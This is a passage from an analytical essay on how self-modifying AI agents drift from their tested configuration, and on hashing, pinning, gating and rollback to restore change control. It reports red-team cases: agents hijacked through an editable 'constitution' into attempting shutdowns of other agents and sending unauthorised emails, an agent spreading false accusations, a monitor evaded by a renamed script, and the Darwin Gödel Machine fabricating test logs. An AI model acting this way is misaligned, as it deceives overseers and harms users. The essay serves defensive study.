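Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, observed agents influencing one another outside a benchmark. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with a group of OpenClaw agents and trying to make them fail. The agents had email accounts and shell access in addition to OpenClaw's usual memory and instruction files. Four used the model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

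The study consists of eleven case studies and five attempts that did not go as the researchers expected. It gives no failure rates because the researchers aimed to show that certain failures can happen and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Shapira and colleagues explain in the web version of the paper that they also went against OpenClaw's security recommendations by letting untrusted people contact the agents directly.

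In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Doug to teach another, Mira, how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked automated visitors. The agents compared their setups, and Mira succeeded with an alternative link from Doug. Doug also shared its own browser configuration. The cooperation was useful, but Doug was also teaching Mira how to get around a website's restrictions.

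Another case shows how an outsider can keep control of an agent after a single conversation. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added "holidays" with their own rules. On one holiday, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server and sent emails without permission.

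Ash then shared the constitution with another agent without being asked. The paper documents the sharing and the attempted shutdowns, but doesn't show that any other agent adopted the rules. A check that compared only Ash's own files would have missed the new instructions, because the link in Ash's memory stayed the same while the rules it linked to changed.

A third case took place after the two weeks ended. A researcher impersonated Ash's owner, made false accusations against a person and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its contacts and tried to post the accusations on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended. Within minutes, other participants were asking about the message.

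### When agents refuse bad advice or warn each other

The same study includes several cases in which agents resisted. A researcher tried to make one agent send the others a disguised message that would have led them to reveal information and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the message, recognised its purpose and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

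In another case, a researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to learn about their systems. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests from that person. Doug's warning seems to have made Mira more cautious, although the paper does not report a later test of whether Mira kept to its decision.

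Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. The agents Doug and Mira both rejected someone's claim that their owner's accounts had been stolen, and praised each other's caution. But they had checked the claim by asking the account that might have been stolen. Two agents that rely on the same faulty check provide little more protection than one.

Agents on Moltbook show signs of similar caution. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found language that could prompt action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts, and these posts attracted a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. The study identified both instructions and warnings by keywords, so a harmless post containing "use" or "should" could count as an instruction. It also had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions or heeded the warnings.

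Forgetting a past warning can also make an agent less safe. An agent called Ash recognised an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, and refused to obey. When the same person opened a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the false identity.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents with examples of refusals saved in memory carried out fewer harmful requests, but also refused more harmless ones. Similarly, if the coding assistant learned to ask before every deletion, it would protect the survey data but interrupt the programmer over every temporary file. It would be more useful for the assistant to learn to ask only when it cannot confirm that the files are replaceable.

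## Why does a pre-release evaluation stop describing the deployed agent?

An evaluation carried out before release describes the agent in use only while the two have the same configuration. The reasoning behind such a test has three steps:

1. Evaluators measured a result with configuration K(0).
2. Users run configuration K(0).
3. The result therefore holds for the agent that people use.

Suppose the company tested version 2.4 of the coding assistant on 500 programming tasks, and the assistant ran the full set of tests before saving code in 98% of them. Once one copy saves Monday's note about the slow tests, K(0) becomes K(t), and the second step is false for that copy. The 98% is still a correct measurement of version 2.4 as shipped, but nobody can infer from it what this copy will do on Tuesday.

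*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers a government institute that tests a model before its release. The institute's report is useful because it describes the same model that ships. If the model kept learning from its users, the article argues, the evaluation would have a "half-life", because every conversation could make the model less like the one tested.

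### One result for every copy and every day

The two assumptions that Pacchiardi and colleagues identified, that a result holds over time and for every user, can fail separately.

With a shared pool such as SkillClaw's, every agent receives the same new skills each morning. The agents change daily but remain the same as one another, so one new test a day could cover them all. If a company instead lets each customer choose a set of tools at installation and then blocks further changes, the agents differ between customers but stay the same over time, so each needs one test. Assistants that keep their own notes differ from one another and also change over time, so a thousand copies could produce up to 30,000 different daily configurations in a 30-day month.

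Identical copies of an agent can also come to behave differently because an agent's behaviour affects the tasks it receives next. If one copy of a coding assistant skips the slow tests, it may save more broken code, and its programmer will ask for more repairs. It learns from those repairs, while a copy that ran the full tests gets different work and learns something else. Evaluators who give every copy the same fixed list of tasks would not reproduce this effect.

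### Monitors that rely on the same test

Many companies also use monitors after release, which are programs that check an agent's inputs, outputs or written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that monitors also depend on the agent staying the same, because developers use pre-release evaluations to decide which inputs to block and which patterns of reasoning to flag.

For example, suppose the coding assistant always typed out its deletion commands during testing, and the company built a monitor that flags those commands. The assistant later saves its clean-up steps as a script called "tidy". The monitor now receives only a command to run "tidy" and does not flag it, even though the script deletes the same files. A monitor can also become too strict if it flags requests that the agent has since learned to handle safely.

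A change to the agent can therefore make the test result out of date and weaken the monitor at the same time. Some monitors are less affected. For example, a filter for abusive language should still work after the agent learns a new skill, because abusive words look the same whatever configuration produced them.

### Combinations that nobody tested

A small addition to an agent can create many new combinations. As an illustration, suppose evaluators tested an agent with 20 tools and checked every pair for harmful interactions. The number of pairs among n tools is

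n(n − 1) / 2

An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools. If it adds five tools after release, it has 300 pairs, and the evaluators never tested 110 of them. Ten of those pairs contain two new tools, and the other 100 combine a new tool with an old one. Testing each new tool on its own would miss all 110.

Two additions to an agent can be dangerous together even when each is harmless by itself. For example, an agent with one skill that reads private files and another that sends data could send the files to a stranger, even if neither skill could do so alone. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such combinations among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. By the study's rules, 651 of the skills were safe on their own. An automatic scan flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills.

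Most of those flags were false alarms. A person checked a sample of 200 with help from two language models, and the researchers estimate from it that 18.2% of the flagged combinations were real risks. With an extra assumption about pairs flagged for several reasons, they estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, four or five of the 110 untested pairs in the illustration would be risky. A real agent's tools are not a random sample from ClawHub, so this calculation only indicates that the number could be small without being zero.

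Adding skills can also make an agent less capable, even if each one helps on its own. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) discusses an experiment by Song and Wei that began with sets of skills in which every skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 percentage points. Expanding these sets to 202 skills lowered the pass rate by 21 percentage points. The experiment covered only 38 combinations of task and model, chosen because the skills had helped there. If the researchers used the same runs to choose the combinations and to measure the original pass rates, luck in those runs would exaggerate the later fall. Zhang treats the result as a case study rather than a typical effect, and concludes that a test of one skill library does not support claims about later versions of it.

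Different parts of the configuration can also interact. Ke and colleagues found that the memory method that worked best when an agent's set of tools grew did badly when its set of skills grew instead. The method's pass rate fell to 4.4%, while two other memory methods scored about 17%. The researchers suspect that memories about using tools distracted the agent from the procedures in its skills. An evaluator who had tested the method only with a growing set of tools would have recommended it.

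### How quickly a fleet moves away from the tested version

A second illustration concerns time. Suppose a company releases 1,000 identical agents, and each unchanged agent has a 10% chance per day of making its first persistent change. The expected number that still match the tested configuration after t days is

1,000 × 0.9ᵗ

After a week, about 478 agents would still be in the tested configuration, and after 30 days, about 42. Over the month, these agents would account for only about 30% of the fleet's working days. The half-life, to use the Oxford article's term, would be about six and a half days.

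The 10% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1% a day, about 740 agents would still match after a month. The calculation also assumes that no agent returns to its original configuration. For an assistant that takes notes by default, even 10% a day could be too low, because one saved sentence counts as a change.

### A changed configuration can behave the same way

The other 958 agents in this fleet are not necessarily worse or even noticeably different. For example, one may have saved the programmer's preferred date format. The release test no longer gives a reason to believe that its result holds for these agents, but no evidence contradicts the result either, because nobody has measured them.

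Wang and colleagues describe a case where the model mattered more than the installed skills. They asked agents with risky pairs of skills to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to do so in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison that changed only the skills, the agent complied most often with none installed, in 17 of 18 trials. A risky pair of skills made the harmful action possible but did not make the agent more likely to comply.

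Finding out whether a change matters requires comparing the agent before and after it. For claims that an agent has learned something, *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating personal agents, recommends testing both versions on tasks not used in the update, and drawing no conclusion about the cause if the versions cannot be matched. The same standard is reasonable for claims that an agent has become less safe.

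The rest of the configuration must also stay fixed during the comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a skill can shorten the model's input. If the agent then does better, the cause could be the missing instructions or the shorter input.

A single comparison can also mislead because scores vary from run to run. When Guo and colleagues repeatedly tested GPT-5.6-Luna with the original expert skills, it averaged 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across full evaluations. With skills that the model had rewritten thirty times, it averaged 26.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The difference between one evaluation of each version would therefore have a standard deviation of about 6 points. One comparison would usually be enough to detect a loss of 13 points, but if the true loss were only 3 points and the errors followed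 a normal distribution, the changed agent would score at least as well as the original about 30% of the time.

### Can a safety margin cover later changes?

Evaluators can allow for improvements after release by estimating how capable an agent could become. They give the model good tools and plenty of computing time, a practice called elicitation, and then add a safety margin to the result. METR (2024) suggested such a margin to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next evaluation, or that outsiders make, particularly if they steal the model's weights.

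According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must also match the expected use of the model and the abilities of people who might misuse it. The Code's examples include better tools, better software around the model and further training.

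To write the argument down, let C(K) be an agent's ability at a dangerous task in configuration K. Let K* be the strong configuration that the evaluators test, m the safety margin and L the level of ability that would be unacceptable. The agent stays below that level if

C(K(t)) ≤ C(K*) + m < L

for every configuration K(t) that it can reach. The agent is free to change, because the argument needs only an upper limit and does not require K(t) to equal K(0). If the limit is correct, the static release assumption is unnecessary for that capability.

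Whether the limit is correct depends on how good K* was. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on programming problems with the same model, so a margin of ten points above the first agent's score would have been far too small. A test that began with the best agent would have needed a much smaller margin. An agent's failure on a test is also weak evidence of a limit, since an untried tool or prompt might let it succeed.

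Developers do not always explain how they choose the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 25% for its account of how it allows for improvements after training. The developer's framework mentioned a "safety buffer" but, according to the assessment, needed more detail on which improvements the developer had considered and how it had forecast their effects.

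A margin is less useful for tendencies, such as how often an agent refuses a harmful request or asks before deleting a file. Better tools generally raise the limit of what an agent can do, but they have no predictable effect on its caution. A well-equipped test agent might refuse 99% of harmful requests, while a less capable one with a few weeks of memories might refuse only half.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid this problem by assuming the agent has the worst tendencies. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers already test some models without their safety training. If even that version cannot help someone make a biological weapon, it matters less whether the released version later becomes more willing to try. But this approach doesn't work for the survey data on the programmer's shared drive. The coding assistant is able to delete that data on the day of its release, and only its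 habit of asking first prevents this. For such harms, evaluators have to measure the tendency itself, which can change after release.

### Files are easier to repair than weights

Another objection is that changes to an agent's files are a minor problem because people can read and delete the files. The Oxford article excludes memory and stored documents from its argument for this reason. Someone can delete a harmful document, but there is no reliable method for removing a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

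Lin and colleagues similarly describe changes to text as separate and reversible, but say that nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. A developer could restore a saved copy of the old weights, but would also lose everything useful the model had learned since.

Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless include stored memories and skills, because their criterion is whether past experience changes how the system responds. They attribute the Oxford article to Fazl Barez, one of their co-authors, so the disagreement is probably about each work's scope rather than the facts.

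The Oxford article excludes files because of how easily someone can repair the agent, but a release test's validity depends on whether the agent still matches the one tested. Monday's note takes seconds to delete, but the release test does not describe that assistant until someone deletes the note. It therefore makes more sense to include stored files when judging whether a release test still applies, especially since harmless memories alone have made agents refuse fewer harmful requests.

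Changes to readable files are still much easier to interpret than changes to weights, because the company can compare an assistant's current files with the released version line by line. If the programmer deletes the note and any skill the assistant based on it, and nothing else has changed, the assistant returns to K(0) and the original result applies again.

But a person can read a file without seeing how it will affect the agent. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents with stored experience of a service tended to stop checking whether its rules had changed. They copied the outdated method 69% of the time when the tool's definition showed the change, and 99% of the time when only the documentation described it. Labelling the memories with the service's version made little difference. Someone inspecting such a memory would find an accurate record of what had worked before, and nothing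 to suggest that it would make the agent less careful.

### Release tests were already imperfect

Even before agents could change themselves, evaluations were uncertain guides to deployment because the tested version of a model could differ from the released one. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), two government institutes that test AI models, evaluated a version of OpenAI's o1 before its release. They warned that testing an updated version might produce different findings, and called their results a partial assessment at a particular point in time.

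Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the related objection that nobody could test all the agents users might build around a released model. They agree that evaluators need better ways to study those agents, and regard this as part of the same work. Self-change makes testing harder because the agent can change its design without its user choosing a new one.

Both problems affect how far a test result can be from an agent's real behaviour. Let B(K) be the true rate at which an agent in configuration K behaves safely in normal use, and let R be the rate that evaluators measured before release. The gap between the agent's current behaviour and the test result is then

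B(K(t)) − R = [B(K(t)) − B(K(0))] + [B(K(0)) − R]

The second bracket is the ordinary error of the test, which evaluators can reduce before release with more realistic tasks and more runs. The objection is right that a gap always existed, but self-change adds the first bracket, the effect of changes after release, which no amount of extra testing of K(0) will reduce.

Self-change also makes experience after release less informative. If 1,000 identical assistants work for 30 days without deleting anything important, they provide 30,000 days of evidence about one configuration. If each assistant has changed in its own way, those days are spread across many configurations, some of which may have been used for only a day or two. A few copies could be dangerous even if the fleet's overall record is good.

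### What a release test can still support

Evaluators can still make claims about the model if its weights stay fixed. For example, they can report that a model with a certain set of tools completed 10% of a series of hacking tasks. That result remains informative when a user adds a note, because it describes the model under stated conditions rather than the user's agent. The Code of Practice also mainly covers models. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models and not to AI systems built with them, though it treats evaluation as necessary throughout a model's life. A company that uses such a model in an agent needs separate evidence about the agent.

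A test can also cover a limited set of configurations if something outside the agent keeps it within that set. Suppose the coding assistant can only choose tools from an approved list of 25. Evaluators could test all 300 pairs before release, and a later switch from one approved tool to another would not create an untested pair. They could not test every combination of any size, because 25 tools allow more than 33 million. Claims about all of these combinations would have to rely on a sample, and Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a sample of harmless cases cannot rule out a rare sequence of events that leads to harm.

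Restrictions enforced by the harness can provide firmer evidence. If the sandbox blocks all network access and the assistant cannot edit the sandbox, it cannot send files over the network, whatever its notes contain. To confirm this, evaluators need to test the sandbox rather than millions of combinations of tools and notes.

Evaluators could also state how long they expect a result to apply, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls a validity horizon. If a share p of the unchanged agents changes each day, at least 90% of the fleet still matches the tested configuration for

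t = ln 0.9 / ln(1 − p)

days. This gives one day if 10% of the unchanged agents change daily, about ten days at 1%, and about 105 days at 0.1%. A company would need to record changes to estimate p, and it would need to look separately at changes that many agents receive at once. A period based on behaviour could be longer, since many changes are harmless, but it would also be harder to estimate. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that small differences between learning systems might grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasts, and that researchers have yet to establish how often this happens in AI agents.

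## Where do change control and CI/CD fail, and what can replace each step?

A release pipeline can check only the changes that pass through it. When an agent saves a note or installs a skill on a user's machine, no engineer commits a change, so the review, build and tests never start.

Change control, an organisation's rules for approving changes, can have the same gap. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces its configuration section for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, and then to review, approve and record those changes. An organisation that lists program releases but not skills or memory files can therefore comply with CM-3 while its agents change every day. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue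 to single agents and to groups of agents, but in October 2026 its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both as proposed use cases.

Each step of the pipeline depends on an assumption that a runtime change can break:

| Step | What it assumes | How a runtime change bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A version number identifies everything that runs | The agent's files change but the number stays the same |
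| Review | Someone sees each edit before it takes effect | The agent writes directly to the folder that the harness loads |
| Reproducible build | The same recorded sources always give the same program | A skill's name and version can refer to different files on different days |
| Automated tests | The tests run on what users will get | Saving a file does not start any tests |
| Staged rollout | The company decides who gets a change first | A publisher's update is open to every agent at once, and an agent's own change has no first group |
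| Rollback | Reinstalling the earlier version restores the earlier behaviour | Notes and skills survive the reinstallation |
| Audit | The release record shows what was running | The record stops on the day of the release |

### Identification with a hashed inventory

A company can replace the version number with a list of every item in the configuration and its hash. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

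OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, recommends an inventory of this kind for skills. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) lists the name, version, hash, installation date, installer and last scan result. The same record can cover the other parts of the configuration, and a further hash can combine them into a single fingerprint:

F(t) = hash(hash(M), hash(H), hash(I), hash(N), hash(T), hash(S), hash(P))

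If F(t) = F(0), every item in the inventory still matches the release. After Monday's note about the slow tests, the fingerprint differs, and the separate hashes show that only the memory has changed.

A company cannot hash every part of an agent. If it uses a model through an online service, it can record the model's name but cannot hash its weights. It can hash the descriptions that a tool server sends, but not the program behind them. A hash of the agent's memory would not change when someone edits a document that the memory only links to, like Ash's constitution in *Agents of Chaos*. The harness would have to hash the document itself each time the agent read it.

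Computing hashes takes very little compute, but interpreting the differences is harder because the hash changes whether the agent saves a date format or a dangerous skill. Organisations can record the result under NIST's control CM-8(6), which covers the assessed configuration and any approved deviations from it.

### Review before a change takes effect

The company can restore review by making instruction files and skills read-only for the agent and giving it a separate folder for proposals. A person, or a program outside the agent, then moves accepted proposals into the folder that the harness loads. The operating system or sandbox has to enforce these permissions.

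OWASP's proposed skill format blocks skills from writing to OpenClaw's SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md without explicit permission. If a company extended that block to the agent itself, the agent could no longer update its long-term memory. The company could leave the notes writable and protect only the rules and skills, but then the note about the slow tests would still take effect.

OpenClaw can reload a skill mid-session, so an edited skill can take effect without a restart. OWASP recommends a "freeze" mode that turns this feature off for deployed agents.

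Review takes a lot of labour. If 1,000 assistants each propose one persistent change every ten days, reviewing the 100 daily proposals at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. The company could send people only the proposals that give an agent more authority. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes reviews that compare versioned descriptions of an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval rules. Such a review would catch a new email tool but miss the note about the slow tests, which makes the assistant less careful without giving it any new power.

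### Pinned and signed skills

A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the recorded sources and get the same program. Skill installations often aren't reproducible. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), a skill's "version" tends to mean whatever the publisher's main branch contains at download. Loaders typically record the names and versions of installed skills but not their hashes. Many loaders also update skills at the next launch, and they don't ask again if the new version requires a password or key that the old one didn't.

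Pinning fixes a skill to particular content. *Manage agent skills with GitHub CLI* (GitHub, 2026) introduced a command that can pin a skill to a release tag or a commit (a recorded state of the publisher's files). The command skips pinned skills when it updates the others. It also stores a hash of the publisher's folder, so it can detect new content under an old version number. Publishers can make their releases immutable. According to the Arch Linux manual page *gh skill install*, the command takes the latest tagged release if the user or agent doesn't specify a version, or the current main branch if there is no tagged release.

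GitHub's command writes the hash into the skill's own SKILL.md file, so every copy of the skill includes it. However, that hash describes the publisher's folder at installation, and an agent that can edit the skill can edit the hash too. To detect local edits, the company needs to compute a second hash after installation and keep it where the agent cannot write.

A signature also shows who approved the content. A reviewer signs the hash with a private key, and the harness refuses any skill without a valid signature. This prevents silent substitution, but a signed skill can still be harmful if the reviewer missed something. GitHub does not verify the skills its command installs, and it recommends that users inspect them before installation. FedRAMP requires signed components only for its Class D services and accepts hashes where signatures are unavailable.

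The main drawback of pinning is that fixes arrive late, because a pinned skill keeps its flaws until someone changes the pinned version. OWASP cites a count of 12,812 OpenClaw installations that attackers could have taken over because users had not yet updated after a flaw was disclosed.

How often someone would need to do so depends on how skills change. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected the histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub between September 2025 and April 2026. Of the gaps between one change to a skill and the next, 83.1% were shorter than a week and 6.0% were longer than a month. But 58.5% of the skills changed fewer than five times after their creation, and only 4% changed more than 20 times. The study included only skills with more than three commits, so the average skill on GitHub probably changes less often than these figures suggest.

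Skills seem to change in bursts, so a company could save work by waiting until changes to a new skill slow down before approving it. A small group of skills needs continual attention, though. Of the skills with more than 20 changes, 86.9% came with extra documents, scripts or project files, which also make them slower to review.

Pinning the skill's folder freezes only the files inside it. If the skill's script installs other software, or its instructions tell the agent to read a web page, that software or page can change while the hash stays the same. The company can keep its own copies of both, but then someone has to maintain them.

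### Tests that start when the configuration changes

In CI/CD, a recorded edit starts the tests. For a self-modifying agent, a changed hash can start them instead, and the change can wait in the proposals folder until an admission gate accepts it.

The agent must not be able to weaken those tests. *Position* (2026) proposes A-Evolve, a framework that commits an update only if all checks pass but also treats the tests as editable. Tests sometimes need editing, for instance when an online service changes its data format and an old test still expects the previous one. But an agent that can edit both a skill and its test could make a bad skill pass. The company could let the agent add tests but allow only people to delete or relax them.

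A skill's own checks are a poor substitute for outside tests. Huang and colleagues found steps for verifying the result in only 35.2% of skills, based on labels from a language model that agreed with people about 88% of the time. A publisher's good intentions are also weak evidence. The researchers ran two security scanners on 876 changes that publishers had made to improve security:

| Scanner | Fewer serious risks after the change | Same number | More |
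|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

The large middle column does not show that most of these fixes failed, because a scanner may miss a real improvement, and a skill with no reported risks beforehand could not score better afterwards. The changes in the last column are more worrying, because a company that automatically accepted every change described as a security fix would have accepted them too. Huang and colleagues recommend regression-testing skills by replaying typical tasks before and after a change and comparing success, safety, retrieval and cost.

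Testing every agent's proposed changes would be expensive. If a company received 100 proposals a day and ran 50 test tasks three times on each of two versions, it would need 30,000 runs a day. When many assistants want the same version of a skill, the company can test it once and share the result, although that test would not cover how the skill interacts with each assistant's notes.

### Rollout and noisy feedback

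Most skill registries offer a new version to every agent as soon as the publisher uploads it, so a harmful version is first tested when an agent installs it. Some package managers (programs that install ordinary software components) now hold new versions back for 24 to 72 hours. *Skills registry threat models* reports that this delay is not yet common for skills.

A company can recreate the missing stages with its own copy of the registry. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* cites a proposal by Ponduru in which a change goes through a replay of old tasks, a sandbox, a small group of users and an independent review before its wider release. Suppose the small group has ten assistants that each do ten tasks a day for three days. A change that harms 1% of tasks would have about a 95% chance of causing harm at least once in those 300 tasks, but at a rate of 0.1% the chance is only 26%.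 The rollout would probably miss the rarer problem, and it would catch the more common one only if someone recognised the harm.

A change that an assistant writes for itself can't be tried on a first group of users, because only that assistant receives it. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns against changing agents at runtime based on noisy feedback, meaning feedback that doesn't reliably indicate good work. For example, if programmers rate faster answers higher, the assistant could learn to skip the slow tests.

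AWS recommends collecting feedback on each tool call, task and session. When evaluations show a systematic decline, AWS tries new prompts offline, compares them on benchmarks and gradually releases the best one. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter version. A pipeline outside the agent produces one release candidate at a time and, when deciding whether to release it, gives special weight to tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails.

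AWS offers no experiment to support its advice, and it sells the evaluation service it recommends. But the advice fits the large losses that occurred when models rewrote skills without test results. AWS's main argument is that one bad automatic update can affect the whole fleet. This applies more to shared pools such as SkillClaw than to private notes, which affect one copy unless the agent shares them. However, central updates would rarely include the local facts that make memory useful, such as one company's nightly billing job.

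### Rollback of saved state

Reinstalling a misbehaving agent may not fix it, because the fault can be in a note or skill that the installer doesn't replace. Rollback then requires a snapshot, which is a copy of the full configuration saved before the change. NIST's control CM-2(3) already requires organisations to keep earlier baseline configurations for rollback. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon*, a blog post on tianpan.co, suggests giving each change a name, a version and a tested way to reverse it, as with planned changes to a database's structure.

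A system with a gate still needs rollback, because a bad change can pass the gate. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a study of long-lived robot systems, backs up its gate with a rollback path and tests both by deliberately introducing regressions.

Restoring a snapshot also removes the useful things the agent has learned since. The company could delete only the harmful skill, but that skill may have influenced notes the agent wrote. To find those notes, the company needs provenance records that show which skills the agent had loaded when it wrote each one.

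No snapshot of the agent covers the world outside it. Let E(t) be the state of everything the agent can affect, including mailboxes, databases and other agents. If the company restores the configuration from day 8 on day 12, the result is

(K(8), E(12))

The emails the agent sent are still in other people's inboxes, and the records it altered are still altered. A database backup can restore the records but would also erase legitimate work people have done since. Agents that copied the harmful skill still have it.

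An agent restored to its day 8 memory has no record of a message it sent on day 12, so it might send the message again. The company should therefore keep the action log separate from the snapshot and give the restored agent a summary of what it has already done.

If nobody can reverse an action, safeguards have to apply before it takes effect. The harness can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move deleted files to a recovery folder or ask a person before changing customer data. These measures slow down legitimate work, and a delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

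### A log that identifies the configuration

An audit needs to connect each action with the configuration that produced it. For every action, the harness can record the time, the command, the fingerprint F(t), the skills in the model's input and any approval. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends a simpler version, tagging deployments, configuration updates and model changes so that a company can trace a shift in quality to one of them.

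The agent should not write this log itself. According to the blog post on self-modifying agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine fabricated records of tool use that made it look as if it had run tests. A log that the harness sends to a separate machine is harder to falsify.

Snapshots take up storage and raise privacy problems. A fingerprint is useful only if the company also keeps the files it was computed from, and those files may include personal details from the agent's notes. If a user asks the company to delete those details, it may have to remove them from old snapshots too, and then it can no longer fully reconstruct the earlier version of the agent.

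### Twelve days with one skill

The following invented case combines these failures. A software company uses version 2.4 of the coding assistant, which can read the company's bug reports and send email. On day 3, the assistant looks for help writing release notes and installs a skill from a public registry without specifying a version. The skill contains instructions to summarise the finished bug reports and save the result as a draft email.

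On day 9, the publisher changes the skill to have the agent send the email and mark the reports as announced, because some users found the draft step tedious. The publisher leaves the version number at 1.2, and the assistant's loader fetches the new files at the next launch. On day 12, the assistant emails unfinished release notes, including an engineer's private comments, to 400 customers.

| Day | Event | Release record | Fuller record |
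|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vendor releases version 2.4 | Version 2.4, test results, approval | The same, plus fingerprint F(0) and a snapshot |
| 3 | The assistant installs the skill | Nothing | The skill's source, version and hash, the task that prompted the installation, and no human approval |
| 9 | The publisher changes the skill | Nothing | The same name and version with a new hash, and a comparison showing "save" replaced by "send" |
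| 12 | The assistant sends the email | Nothing | The send command, the fingerprint and the skill that the assistant had loaded |

An investigator who has only the release record knows that version 2.4 passed its tests and has not changed for twelve days. A fresh copy would not have the skill and would probably not repeat the mistake, so the investigator might blame the model's randomness or the wording of the programmer's request. Reinstalling version 2.4 would leave the skill in the original agent, which could then make the same mistake in the next set of release notes.

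The fuller record points to the change on day 9, but it doesn't prove that the change caused the failure, because the model might have sent the email anyway. To check, the investigator can restore the configuration from day 12 in a sandbox with a fake mail server, run the task several times with each version of the skill, and compare the results. The inventory also shows which other assistants have a skill with the same hash, so the company can remove it before they send anything.

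A review on day 3 would probably have approved the skill, because that version was harmless. Pinning the skill to a hash would have kept out the change on day 9. A 72-hour delay would have held the new version back only until day 12, so it might not have prevented anything. Requiring confirmation before any email to customers would have worked whatever the skill contained.

### Software already changes after release

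Someone could object that software already changes after release. Companies use feature flags to turn parts of an installed program on or off, programs update themselves overnight, and online learning systems adjust their recommendations as users click. If companies can manage these changes, they might manage changes to agents in the same way.

Much of change control and CI/CD still works for these agents. Package managers took about a decade to switch from recording names to recording hashes, and *skills registry threat models* argues that skill registries now face most of the same problems. In the twelve-day example, the change on day 9 was an ordinary supplier's update, and existing pinning methods would have stopped it.

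An agent's changes are less like feature flags or online learning when the agent chooses or writes them. Engineers write both settings of a feature flag beforehand, so a company with ten flags can list all 1,024 combinations and test some of them. An agent can write instructions that nobody listed. An online learning system may also reach a state that nobody foresaw, but if it only ranks films, it can only produce a different ranking. A new skill can affect every tool the agent already has, because the skill's instructions enter the model's input and the skill usually inherits the agent's permissions.

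A model choosing a component can also be swayed by how the component is described. *Skills registry threat models* cites an experiment in which four models chose between skills that did the same thing. On average, they picked the version with a manipulative description 77.6% of the time, well above chance. These descriptions used phrases such as "officially verified", which any publisher can type. People fall for false claims too, but an agent with permission to search and install can act on one without anyone seeing it.

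Unlike an ordinary program, an agent with a shell might also operate its own change controls, for example by reinstalling a skill without its pin or running the command that approves its own proposal. NIST's CM-5 covers part of this by requiring organisations to restrict who can make changes. The company has to apply that restriction to the agent as well as to its staff, and keep the pins, keys, tests and logs under an account that the agent cannot use.

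### Four policies for persistent change

A company can combine these replacements into policies that differ in how much the agent may change:

| Policy | Safety | Usefulness | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persistent change: the harness restores K(0) before each session | The release test stays relevant, though tool servers and linked pages can still change | The agent forgets preferences and repeats mistakes | Low after release |
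| Approved list: the agent may add only pinned items that the company has tested | The company can test each item and many combinations in advance | Meets common needs but misses local knowledge | Moderate, and recurs with each new version |
| Gated change: the agent may propose anything, and an outside check decides | Depends on what the tests cover | The agent can learn from its own work | High, because someone must build and maintain the tests |
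| Free change with monitoring | Harm can occur before anyone reacts, and monitors can become outdated | Adapts fastest, for better or worse | Low until something fails |

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, ran an experiment that resembles this comparison, although it measured only performance. Their system divides a completed task into parts and works out whether a skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment caused each result. It changes the library only when a success contains something reusable. The researchers compared this with fixed libraries and with skill-creator, a method that turns finished tasks into skills without that analysis. The table shows success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that each agent attempted five times:

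| Model | No skills | Fixed library from earlier tasks | Fixed library of public skills | Gated updates | Updates without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 58.9% | 54.8% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
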